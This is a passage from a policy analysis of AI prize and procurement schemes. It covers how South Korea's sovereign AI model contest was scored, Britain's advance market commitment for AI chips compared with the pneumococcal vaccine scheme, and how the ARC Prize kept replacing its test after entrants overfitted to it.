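Whether the borrowed encoder matters depends on why the government wants independence. If it fears that a foreign supplier will cut off access, Naver's encoder was harmless, because Naver had its own copy and a licence to use it. If it wants Korean engineers to know how to train every part of a model, the borrowed encoder is a gap. Ryu's main complaint, that teams should not free-ride on others' training experience, fits the second aim. But the 95% performance target works against that aim, since a team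 can often reach a high score sooner by reusing good parts.

The rule also penalized a team for something it had disclosed. The experts could check training logs, so a team that hid a borrowed component would have risked being caught. But when officials enforce a pass-or-fail rule using a company's own report, the next company has a reason to write a vaguer one. The ministry said afterwards that it would make the standard more specific and might base points on how much of the training a team had done itself. Teams would then no longer fail outright under this rule, but judges would have to decide how many points an encoder is worth.

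To fill the empty place, the ministry held an extra call for entrants, open even to the teams it had just removed. Reporters asked whether this was favouritism, and Ryu denied it. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company that had not made the original five, all declined. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports a view in the industry that the benefits of trying again were small compared with the risks. A second public failure could hurt a famous company more than the chips would help it. Motif Technologies, a small start-up, took the place.

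Naver still won a state project after its elimination. In September 2026 the ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to build a national AI model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times (2026).

### How the best benchmark score lost

The second evaluation, in August 2026, kept the 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what counted towards them. The largest benchmark was now the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, reasoning and other skills into one score out of 100. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, supplied a second benchmark that included Korean language and safety. A panel of 185 members of the public joined the 49 start-up founders.

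Motif's model scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. The ministry eliminated Motif, the only team that had not been evaluated before.

The government first refused to say who had won each category. Two days later, after criticism that a publicly funded contest was being judged blind, it published the winners but kept the totals and the overall ranking secret, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The table combines those figures with the averages from 서's report for the Korean news site iNews24, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026).

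| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 start-up founders | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

Han (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's scores: 24.6 for benchmarks, 27.1 from the experts and 14.1 from the users, for a total of 65.8. The other three teams averaged about 69.8, four points higher. Motif was 2.8 points ahead of their average on benchmarks, but 2.2 behind with the experts and 4.6 behind with the users.

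Benchmarks carried the most weight, at 40 points, and users the least, at 25. But the users' scores did more to separate the teams, with a gap of 5.0 points between the best and worst team, compared with 4.0 on benchmarks and 2.4 among the experts. Ryu said that no single category had been decisive and that the public panel had not affected who advanced. If so, the 49 founders would be the likeliest source of most of Motif's deficit.

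The ministry's method of converting the index into points also hurt Motif. Officials scaled a score out of 100 directly to points out of 25, so Motif's 47 became about 12 points and LG's 31 became about 8. Motif scored about 50% higher than LG but gained only four points on it. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished about half a point below the average of its rivals, which would probably have put it ahead of one of them. Neither conversion is obviously right. A sponsor that publishes its weights also needs to say how it will scale each score, because the scaling can decide the result.

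Ryu explained that Motif had shown outstanding technology but was weaker in usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry had raised the points experts could award for usability from 10 to 15 after the first round. An official said that the participating teams had agreed to the change and that the ministry had announced it in advance (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

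Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said its review would focus on whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review could find an error in the process, but it could not settle whether 49 founders were right about a model. In October, the same three teams were still the only ones competing.

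### Whether panels resist gaming

Supporters of panels argue that entrants can train a model to do well on a known benchmark but not to impress an expert who asks unexpected questions. The second Korean round offers some support. Around July 2026, AfterQuery, an American training-data company, reportedly offered to help contestants raise particular benchmark scores (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*). The practice, which Koreans called "benchmaxing", is a form of overfitting to prize conditions. One finalist's employee said that even a fairly small model could raise its score by concentrating on one benchmark.

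No public evidence shows that any team took up the offer. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. This offers limited reassurance because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, and a model that has practised thousands of similar questions may give the same answers as one that is simply good at them.

The experts did see evidence that benchmarks don't capture, including training logs and technical reports. In the first round, they objected to Naver's frozen encoder even though the model had passed the benchmarks. A panel that can inspect how a team built its system can enforce rules that can't be checked by testing the system's output.

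The user panels are much less convincing. They judged working services as well as models, so a team with a polished interface had an advantage. Seunghee Park of the data company Nara Knowledge Information made this point in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) and proposed recording the exact model version and system the judges used, so that others could repeat the test. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted usability measured in reproducible numbers such as response time, running cost and results from trials in industry.

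The experts also praised commercial reach. They credited Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom for already using its model in large commercial services, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Rewarding reach is reasonable if the ministry wants a model that people will use, but it favours companies that already have customers or partners, and a small research team cannot make up for that with a better model. Entrants can prepare for such a panel by signing a partnership before the evaluation, much as they can prepare for a benchmark by buying practice questions.

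Panels bring risks that benchmarks don't, and the ministry took several precautions. It drew 200 members of the public at random from about 1,400 volunteers and checked each for ties to the companies, and 185 took part. It also screened out block votes that gave one company full marks or the lowest possible score, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

These steps address bribery and bias, but they cannot show whether the panels chose well. LG had the lowest index score of the four, but both the experts and the public ranked it first. The panels may have recognised qualities the index misses, or responded to a familiar brand and a good presentation. Four models are too few to tell. Actual use would be a better check, and the early signs are poor. In late September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that many workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight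 models, and that the next goal must be AI that users choose, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*.

For the third round, the ministry plans a "moving target" that changes with the technology, and it is discussing the criteria with the three remaining companies, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. This helps it avoid an outdated test, but it also lets the companies argue for criteria that suit them. People at two of the three have already called for changes to the weights, and one of them wants benchmarks to count for less.

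### Chips as a purse

The Korean contest is a tournament, but only partly an inducement prize. The ministry gives each team chips to build its next model, as a grant-maker would, and no team receives a final payment for reaching 95% of the leading models' performance. The chips are push funding during each round, and the threat of losing them before the next round works as pull funding.

The prize is worth a lot to a small company. In the second half of 2026, each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting that many for six months would cost around 40 billion won, somewhat under $30 million. The title of K-AI company may matter more to LG or SK Telecom, which can afford their own chips. It is an official seal of quality, like the agricultural medals that British machine makers once advertised.

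The European Union also awarded computing time in its Large AI Grand Challenge, which asked start-ups and smaller companies for proposals to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch within a year. In June 2024 it chose four winners, Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Tilde and Unbabel, which shared €1 million and eight million hours of chip time on European supercomputers. The winners had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. They received the reward before training the models, so this was effectively a grant competition. Its successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, called for a much larger model and again offered supercomputer time. South Korea requires more evidence, since each team has to produce a new model before it gets the next batch of chips.

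The Korean government has nevertheless lost confidence in this way of reaching the frontier. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the ministry still intends to choose its final two teams in February 2027, but in March it will start a separate programme for frontier AI. The state plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won in the new programme, nearly 40 times the cost of the three teams' chips for half a year. Ryu says in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) that companies and experts agreed that resources should be concentrated instead of spread across competitors. Ryu's target is a model close to the best Chinese open ones, since matching the richest American companies would be unrealistic.

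The ministry has not decided how to choose who gets the money. Ryu wants start-ups and companies outside the current contest to have a fair chance, but also thinks the two finalists have earned some consideration for staying in it. If the ministry favours them, the earlier panels' judgments would also influence a programme many times larger.

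## Britain's advance purchase of AI chips

South Korea's science ministry supplies its contestants with chips so that they can build better models, whereas Britain wants its own companies to make the chips. In December 2026 the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three start-ups, one of which had told investors weeks earlier that its first commercial chip would ship in 2027. The scheme is an advance market commitment (AMC), the best-known example of which paid for vaccines.

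### How the vaccine commitment worked

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and most of the children they kill live in poor countries. Companies knew how to make a vaccine, but they had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay only a few dollars a dose.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, treat this as a hold-up problem, in which the buyer negotiates after the supplier has spent its money. Suppose a factory costs $300 million, each dose costs $2 to make, and the world needs 200 million doses. The company must charge $3.50 a dose to break even. Once the factory is built, though, the company is better off selling at any price above $2 than not selling, so a buyer can offer $2.50 and leave it with a loss of $200 million. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. The buyer can solve the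 problem by committing to a price before the factory is built.

Donors committed $1.5 billion to do this for the pneumococcal vaccine, in a scheme that began in 2009. Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, sets out the terms in *How it works*. The target was 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer received a share of the $1.5 billion in return for promising to supply the same share of those doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, a limit known as the tail price. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the written specification, called the "target product profile".

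The manufacturer collected its share as a top-up of $3.50 on the first 21% of its doses, according to the MSF Access Campaign (2020), the medicines-policy arm of Médecins Sans Frontières. It therefore earned $7.00 on each of those doses and the tail price on the rest. The 21% is consistent with the size of a company's share. A company that promised 50 million doses a year took on a quarter of the target and was entitled to $375 million. At $3.50 a dose, that covers 107 million of the 500 million doses it would supply over ten years, or 21%. Its average price over the contract was $4.25 a dose.

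The high early price lets the company recover the cost of its factory quickly, and the tail price stops the company from raising its price or leaving once the subsidy runs out.

### What the vaccine money bought

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2020 there were three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Prices also fell. Gavi reports an offer of $2.90 a dose by early 2019, and one of $2.00 from a third manufacturer that joined in June 2020.

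The 700,000 figure covers all vaccinated children, including any who would have received a vaccine without the scheme. Pfizer and GSK already had vaccines about to reach the market when the commitment began, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020). They received most of the subsidy, more than $1.2 billion by the MSF Access Campaign's count. The money can have done little to cause the invention of those two vaccines, but it probably bought factory space and a reliable supply for countries that would otherwise have waited.

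The vaccine from the third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, is more likely to have resulted from the commitment. It won quality approval in December 2019, ten years after the commitment's launch, and the institute received $75 million.

MSF also argues that the designers set the price too high because they knew too little about the vaccine's production cost. Even so, the scheme would be good value on quite pessimistic assumptions. The full $1.5 billion comes to about $2,100 per life if the scheme accounted for all 700,000 lives saved, and about $21,000 if it accounted for only one in ten, which is still cheap by the standards of health spending in rich countries. These figures are rough, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed reviews of the 2020 paper, calls for robustness checks on the paper's estimates.

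The most important conclusion for Britain is the formal model's finding that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. When a product is nearly ready, the buyer mostly needs suppliers to build capacity, and it can write a precise specification and estimate the costs. When a product is years away, the buyer can't specify it or estimate its costs very well. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), who also studied the American purchases of Covid-19 vaccines in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, see strong promise in AMCs but think they need to be combined with other measures.

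### From £100 million to three contracts

Britain's government launched its scheme on 20 November 2025. Ministers promised to be the "first customer" for start-ups that make good AI hardware but "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment", and offered up to £100 million, subject to due diligence (UK government, *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*). In a letter headed *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that the state would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a high-performance benchmark. MPs heard the same condition in a debate in March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026).

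The science ministry's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (DSIT, June 2026) raised the sum to £150 million and narrowed it to inference chips, which run a finished model rather than train a new one. The money is part of a £750 million budget for a new supercomputer. Another £250 million will buy more specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million is for established suppliers' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. The machine will join the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that British researchers, small companies and public bodies use for free.

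DSIT planned to award the £150 million that summer. The award came on 6 December, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The three winners have different designs:

- Fractile, founded in 2022, stacks memory directly on top of the processor, because models spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory.
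- OLIX, founded in 2024, is designing a family of chips that each handle one part of running a model.
- Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, does its calculations with light instead of electrons and will supply servers called Iris.

The department gave only the total, which averages £48.9 million each. The chips are due to go live in early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). The notice shows that in late July the department was still looking for a site for them.

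### The specification

The UK government said in June that an advance market commitment (AMC) rests on "pre-agreed technical specifications". The most it has said about its own specification is in the notes to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, where it promises to buy next-generation hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". The tender documents or contracts may well give more detail, but the public statements omit most of the terms that the vaccine scheme specified.

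| Term | Vaccine commitment | Chip commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1.5 billion | £146.8 million in contracts |
| Quantity | 200 million doses a year, supplied for ten years | Not stated; the first phase may use up to 10 megawatts |
| Price | $7.00 for the first 21% of doses, then at most $3.50 | Not stated |
| Specification | Target product profile | Better than the "state of the art" |
| Judge | Independent committee | Not named |
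| Payment | Per dose supplied | Date not stated |
| Failure | No sales and no subsidy | Not stated |
| Later entrants | A third maker joined in 2020 | Three chosen firms; a separate £250 million purchase follows |

"Outperforms" means little until the buyer picks a measure. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and a buyer could care about how fast each user receives them, how much they cost, or how much electricity they take. These goals conflict. Suppose one chip gives each of 10 users 1,000 tokens a second, and another of the same price and power gives each of 500 users 100 tokens a second. The first serves each user ten times faster, but the second produces 50,000 tokens a second in total against 10,000, or five times as many for the same money. A researcher testing a slow, step-by-step agent would want the first, and a hospital summarising a million records would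 want the second.

The date of the comparison matters as much as the measure. If the start-ups must beat the best chip of December 2026, one that is 50% faster will pass, but it could still be behind everything on the market when researchers get access more than a year later. If they must beat the best chip on the day of delivery, the state avoids buying outdated chips, but the start-ups bear the risk that Nvidia's chips improve faster than expected. That risk is hard to finance, and reducing it is much of the point of an AMC. A fixed target that allows for expected progress would be a compromise, though, as with any threshold prize, it could easily prove too high or too low.

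A chip can also be overfitted to a test. Designers must settle the circuits long before delivery, and if the test names one model, they can shape the hardware around it. Organisers could guard against this by testing with models released after the design was final. The June notes describe a similar check, since deployment will expose the chips to many kinds of work. But that exposure begins after installation, so it protects the buyer only if the contracts hold back part of the payment until then.

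### Who tests the chips, and when the money moves

Two bodies could plausibly test the chips. The Scaling Inference Lab, set up by the state research agency ARIA and run by CommonAI, exists to test new AI hardware on realistic work. The site that hosts the supercomputer will also have a part, since DSIT asked applicants how they would support the installation, testing and operation of the new chips. The government has not said that either will decide whether a company gets paid.

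It is also unclear how far payment depends on meeting the benchmark. The 2025 promise was to buy chips once a company had reached the benchmark, but in December ministers spoke of buying hardware early to help companies get their ideas out of the lab. Both statements can hold if the state signs contracts now and pays only for chips that pass a test on delivery, which would make the scheme entirely pull funding. If companies receive money on signing or at stages before delivery, part of it is push funding, like the milestone payments DARPA made before its Urban Challenge.

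Fractile had no production chip in mid-November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026), so the officials who chose it must have relied on designs, simulations or early prototypes, plus a judgement about the team. Governments normally award development contracts this way. The vaccine scheme instead left its offer open, and a company that qualified a decade late could still claim a share. A British start-up that builds a better chip in 2027 will have to compete for the later £250 million, because the first pot is 98% committed.

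There is no published equivalent of the tail price either. For chips, it would be a supplier's promise to keep providing spare parts, software updates and further units at a capped price. Such a promise matters with young companies, because a supercomputer is hard to maintain if the firm that made its chips has closed or moved on to another product.

### Would the companies have built the chips anyway?

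On 11 November, less than four weeks before the award, Fractile announced that it had raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Its founder said the round raised $720 million, and Reuters reported a valuation of $7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). In May, Fractile had raised £165 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.

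If Fractile's contract is near the average, it is worth less than a tenth of the November round. At that round's valuation, the company could have raised another £49 million by selling about 1% of its shares. The contract is also worth less to Fractile than £49 million in cash, because the company has to make and deliver the chips. Fractile would very probably have kept developing its product without the order.

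OLIX is also well funded. It raised $220 million early in 2026 and a further nine-figure sum in the summer, at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). European start-ups in AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €1.6 billion in 2024 and €4.3 billion in 2025, according to Sifted's *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*. The government designed its offer for companies that struggle without investment, but at least two of the three winners no longer fit that description when it chose them.

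Lumai is the most likely exception. The government has announced no large funding round for it, and its approach, computing with light, is further from what the chip industry already does. An order of tens of millions of pounds could determine how quickly such a company grows, or whether it makes a product at all.

The timing doesn't show whether the scheme attracted private money, because investors knew about it for a year before the award. Days after the launch, Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) described the scheme as a way to speed up investment as well as development. Some of the private money may have come in because investors expected a government order. Nobody outside the funds can say how much, but a possible £49 million sale explains little of a rise in value from $1 billion to $7 billion in six months.

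Ministers have a different argument, which doesn't depend on the companies being short of cash. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, Narayan (2026) wrote that when the state buys early it gives start-ups "the proof points and early revenue they need" to attract private investors. DSIT's plan adds that many companies struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible first customer, and that most of the value will come from later orders by large data centres in Britain and abroad. Unlike an investor, who relies on a forecast, a customer runs the machine every day, so a cloud company considering spending billions on an unfamiliar chip would learn a lot from two years of use by several thousand researchers.

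This is the best argument for the purchase, and it is plausible. It would be stronger if the government promised to publish how the chips perform, including any breakdowns, because other buyers will learn little from a sale if they can't see the results. The government is also funding cheaper ways for companies to prove that their hardware works. It is putting £25 million into expanding the Scaling Inference Lab and £9.8 million into a machine at Durham University where companies can show their hardware to customers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). The AMC adds an order large enough to make a company manufacture in quantity.

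Weak additionality would also cost the taxpayer less here than in an ordinary prize. The government wanted a supercomputer anyway, so the inducement costs only what the government pays above an established supplier's price for the same capacity. If a £49 million contract buys computing that would have cost £40 million elsewhere, the inducement costs £9 million. It may cost nothing if the chips are as good as promised, or as much as the full £49 million if they arrive late or fail, so the missing terms on payment and failure matter more than the contract's total value.

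### The state as investor and customer

The British state owns part of at least two of the companies it is buying from. Sovereign AI, its £500 million venture fund, invested in OLIX in the summer and in Fractile in November, and the state-owned British Business Bank joined the Fractile round. The government has not announced a stake in Lumai.

DSIT intended this arrangement, writing in its June plan that the fund would work with the Scaling Inference Lab to validate new technology and build a "pipeline" into the public supercomputers. The fund advertises "Government as your customer" on its website, where it offers a separate £100 million for buying research and development from start-ups. One advantage is that the fund's staff have examined these companies closely and know their finances, so the government is less likely to buy from one that is about to collapse.

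The direct financial conflict is small. Computer Weekly reports a typical stake of £1 million to £10 million. At a valuation of £5 billion, a £10 million stake is 0.2% of Fractile. Even if Fractile made a 50% profit on a £49 million contract, that stake's share would be about £49,000.

If a chip failed its test, officials would have to announce that a company ministers had praised, and in which the state had invested twice over, could not deliver. That could lower the company's value just as it was trying to raise more money. Officials would be under pressure to extend the deadline or accept a lower standard, and without a public specification nobody outside would notice. The obvious remedy is an independent judge, like the vaccine scheme's committee. Britain could let a laboratory with no link to the fund decide whether a chip passes, and publish the result.

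Rival companies have a related worry, that the award favoured British firms. On the day the plan came out, ministers told Parliament that procurement depends on value for money, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers" (UK Parliament, 2026). Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* also notes that the plan does not require the chips to come from British companies. Yet all three winners are British, and DSIT had named all three among the country's leading firms six months before the award. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026), who works at the Bristol centre that runs one of the public supercomputers, named Fractile and OLIX in June as firms that stood to gain. Two days after the award, the Cabinet Office listed the contracts under the heading "Buying British". The three may have been the best bidders, but the government has published neither the scores nor the names of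 the losing bidders.

### What the money rewards

As far as the public terms show, a company earns money under this scheme by making chips that run AI models better than existing ones. Ministers say the aim is AI that is faster, cheaper and uses less electricity. The power limit gives companies some reason to reduce electricity use, because a 10-megawatt site can do more work with chips that use less energy per token.

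Being based in Britain also seems to help. The role of ownership is less clear, because Fractile's backers include American investment firms such as Lightspeed and Redpoint. Britain will gain only partial independence from foreign suppliers, because it has almost no factories that can make the most advanced chips and its designers depend on plants abroad. Hazell illustrates the danger of relying on foreign suppliers with the sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 after an American export order, but British chips would not have kept those models running.

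The government is buying computing capacity regardless of how it will be used. Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, named the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, as one of the users who will benefit, and the institute has already done research on the Bristol machine. The same chips will work equally well for a drug company or a start-up building a coding assistant. DSIT decides who gets time on the machine under a separate access policy, so the AMC itself gives chip designers no reason to add features that make AI easier to monitor or control.

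DSIT's plan says the government can set expectations for security when buying hardware, and praises CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against a common class of software flaws into the processor. But the AMC, as publicly described, requires only better performance, and the £18 million that the plan sets aside for hardware security pays for research in advance. A buyer could specify a security feature in an AMC, just as it could a speed target, provided that someone could test for it.

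## ARC Prize: a private prize whose test keeps being replaced

A buyer that pays for AI by results needs a test that still works after companies have studied it. The fullest public record of entrants overfitting to a test comes from a private contest, ARC Prize, rather than from any government AI prize. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has run the contest every year since 2024. The Foundation publishes scores and winning programs, and it has twice replaced its test, explaining each time what was wrong with the old one.

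### Puzzles, hidden sets and a small computer

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It may offer two answers, one of which must be right in every cell, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so having read a large amount of text should help a solver little.

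The Foundation divides its puzzles into sets. Anyone can download the public set and practise on it. The Foundation uses the semi-private set to rank entries during the contest and to test commercial models. Those models run on their makers' computers, so the makers could in principle see the puzzles. The private set stays on the contest machines, and scores on it determine who gets paid. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, the semi-private and private sets together hold 240 puzzles, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

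The contest runs on Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants upload a program, and Kaggle runs it on fixed hardware with no internet connection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that had four modest graphics processors for twelve hours on one 2026 track and a single larger one for nine hours on the other. Renting that equipment would cost a few tens of dollars. The organisers' technical report on the previous year's contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), put the cost of the best entry at $0.20 a puzzle.

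To be eligible for prize money, entrants must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and any outside work they use must also be open source. According to ARC Prize, they must publish before receiving their official private scores, so a team can't wait for those scores before deciding whether to keep its method secret.

### What entrants exploited in versions one and two

The first Kaggle contest on these puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. The winning program tried sequences of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, until it found one that fitted all the examples. This works when the rules are short. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 sequences of two steps and a million of three, which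 a computer can search, but there are 10 billion sequences of five.

Many of the original puzzles had short rules. In *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version of the test, Chollet and colleagues (2025) found that the 2020 entries had together solved about half of the hidden puzzles. They also worried about four contests using the same 100 hidden puzzles.

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used rules with several steps. The Foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them. An average puzzle took a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

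Brute force was much less useful here, but the Foundation came to think that AI companies had found another way around the test. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones offer little that is new to the model, even though it has never seen them. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

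This shows that the model had learned the format. It is weaker evidence that the model was trained on large numbers of imitation puzzles, because the public set has been online since 2019 and any model trained on web pages could have learned the colour code. The Foundation says only that it believes such training has happened, whether on purpose or by accident.

The complaint also applies to the contest's 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA that trained a small model on artificial puzzles. The model also trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. The rules allowed this, and it was a clever use of a small budget. But a test open to this kind of practice measures preparation as well as reasoning, whether the entrant is a large company or a small team.

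### Version three: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses from a few actions, without being told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy so that a player can learn the basics.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Under the launch rules, the score for a level was

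(human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1

so an agent that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 200 earns 1%. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count. The rule makes brute force expensive, because trying everything uses up actions.

The developers also tried to stop one trick from working on many games. They judged two games too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also ran automatic players that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that these players beat no level after the first. The paper also concludes that hidden sets must differ in kind from the material that designers release. According to ARC Prize, one entrant who won a prize partway through the 2026 contest found that results on the public games were a poor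 guide to the leaderboard.

### Three years of results

| Contest and test | Winning private score | Condition for the Grand Prize | Grand Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 85% | Not won |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 85% | Not won |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Best write-up | $275,000, won |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 100% | $700,000, not won |

The score fell from 53.5% to 24.03% because the test became harder, not because the entrants were worse. The 2024 record was also higher than 53.5%. ARC Prize (2024) reports that it rose to 55.5% during the contest, set by a team called MindsAI, which could not win because it did not publish its code.

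The Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored highest on ARC-AGI-2, and the research group Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes (*Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

The prize money depended less directly on scores than in earlier years. ARC Prize's draft rules had offered $425,000 to the top scorer on ARC-AGI-2. The final version set aside $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges marked from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. The rules also promised a $150,000 bonus to the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but four teams passed that mark and shared it. Sharing the bonus was probably the fair reading of the rules, because the organisers rank everyone on the private set after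 the deadline, so no team is visibly first.

With so few puzzles, luck can also affect whether a program reaches a fixed threshold. If the private set has 120 puzzles, a program that would solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run still has more than a one-in-five chance of scoring 85% or better. Chen's score is far enough above the threshold that this hardly matters, but a sponsor that pays on a threshold should know how much scores can vary by chance.

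The winning score rose from 24% to 91% on the same test within a year, in large part because better free models became available. NVIDIA's 2025 entry used a model with 4 billion parameters. Frieder's 2026 entry used an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 176 billion, and fit it onto the contest hardware by cutting out parts of it and storing most of the rest in three bits per number. On ARC-AGI-2, separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent then inspected the results. Frieder credits many such choices together and no single one. Without the contest the model would still exist, but fewer people would have had a reason to make it run on so little equipment.

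### Why a perfect score won nothing

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a test that the Foundation verified. The $700,000 prize for 100% went unclaimed. OpenAI was not eligible for it, because entries must run offline on Kaggle's hardware with open code and an open model, while GPT-6.2 Astra is unreleased and runs on OpenAI's own computers. The Foundation also tests commercial models on the semi-private set, while contest prizes depend on the private set.

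In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model used a very large amount of computing to score 87.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. This was above the contest's 85% target, but o3 won no prize either.

The milestone and the prize differ in cost almost as much as they do in secrecy. The Foundation spent $18,817 to run an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to a score of 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is hundreds of times what it would cost to rent an entrant's hardware.

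Even the 100% score depends on the software used to run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Foundation's standard software, which passes along only the notes a model writes for itself. The perfect score came from a version the Foundation calls a provider adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with its own adapter.

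OpenAI had pressed for this kind of test. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents work best when they remember what they have done. That is a fair point about how customers use the models, but the standard software has the advantage of treating every company's model alike. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%. Both scores are valid, so a sponsor that intended to pay for "100%" would have to say beforehand which one it meant. The choice makes a difference of about 30 points for OpenAI and nearly 48 for Google.

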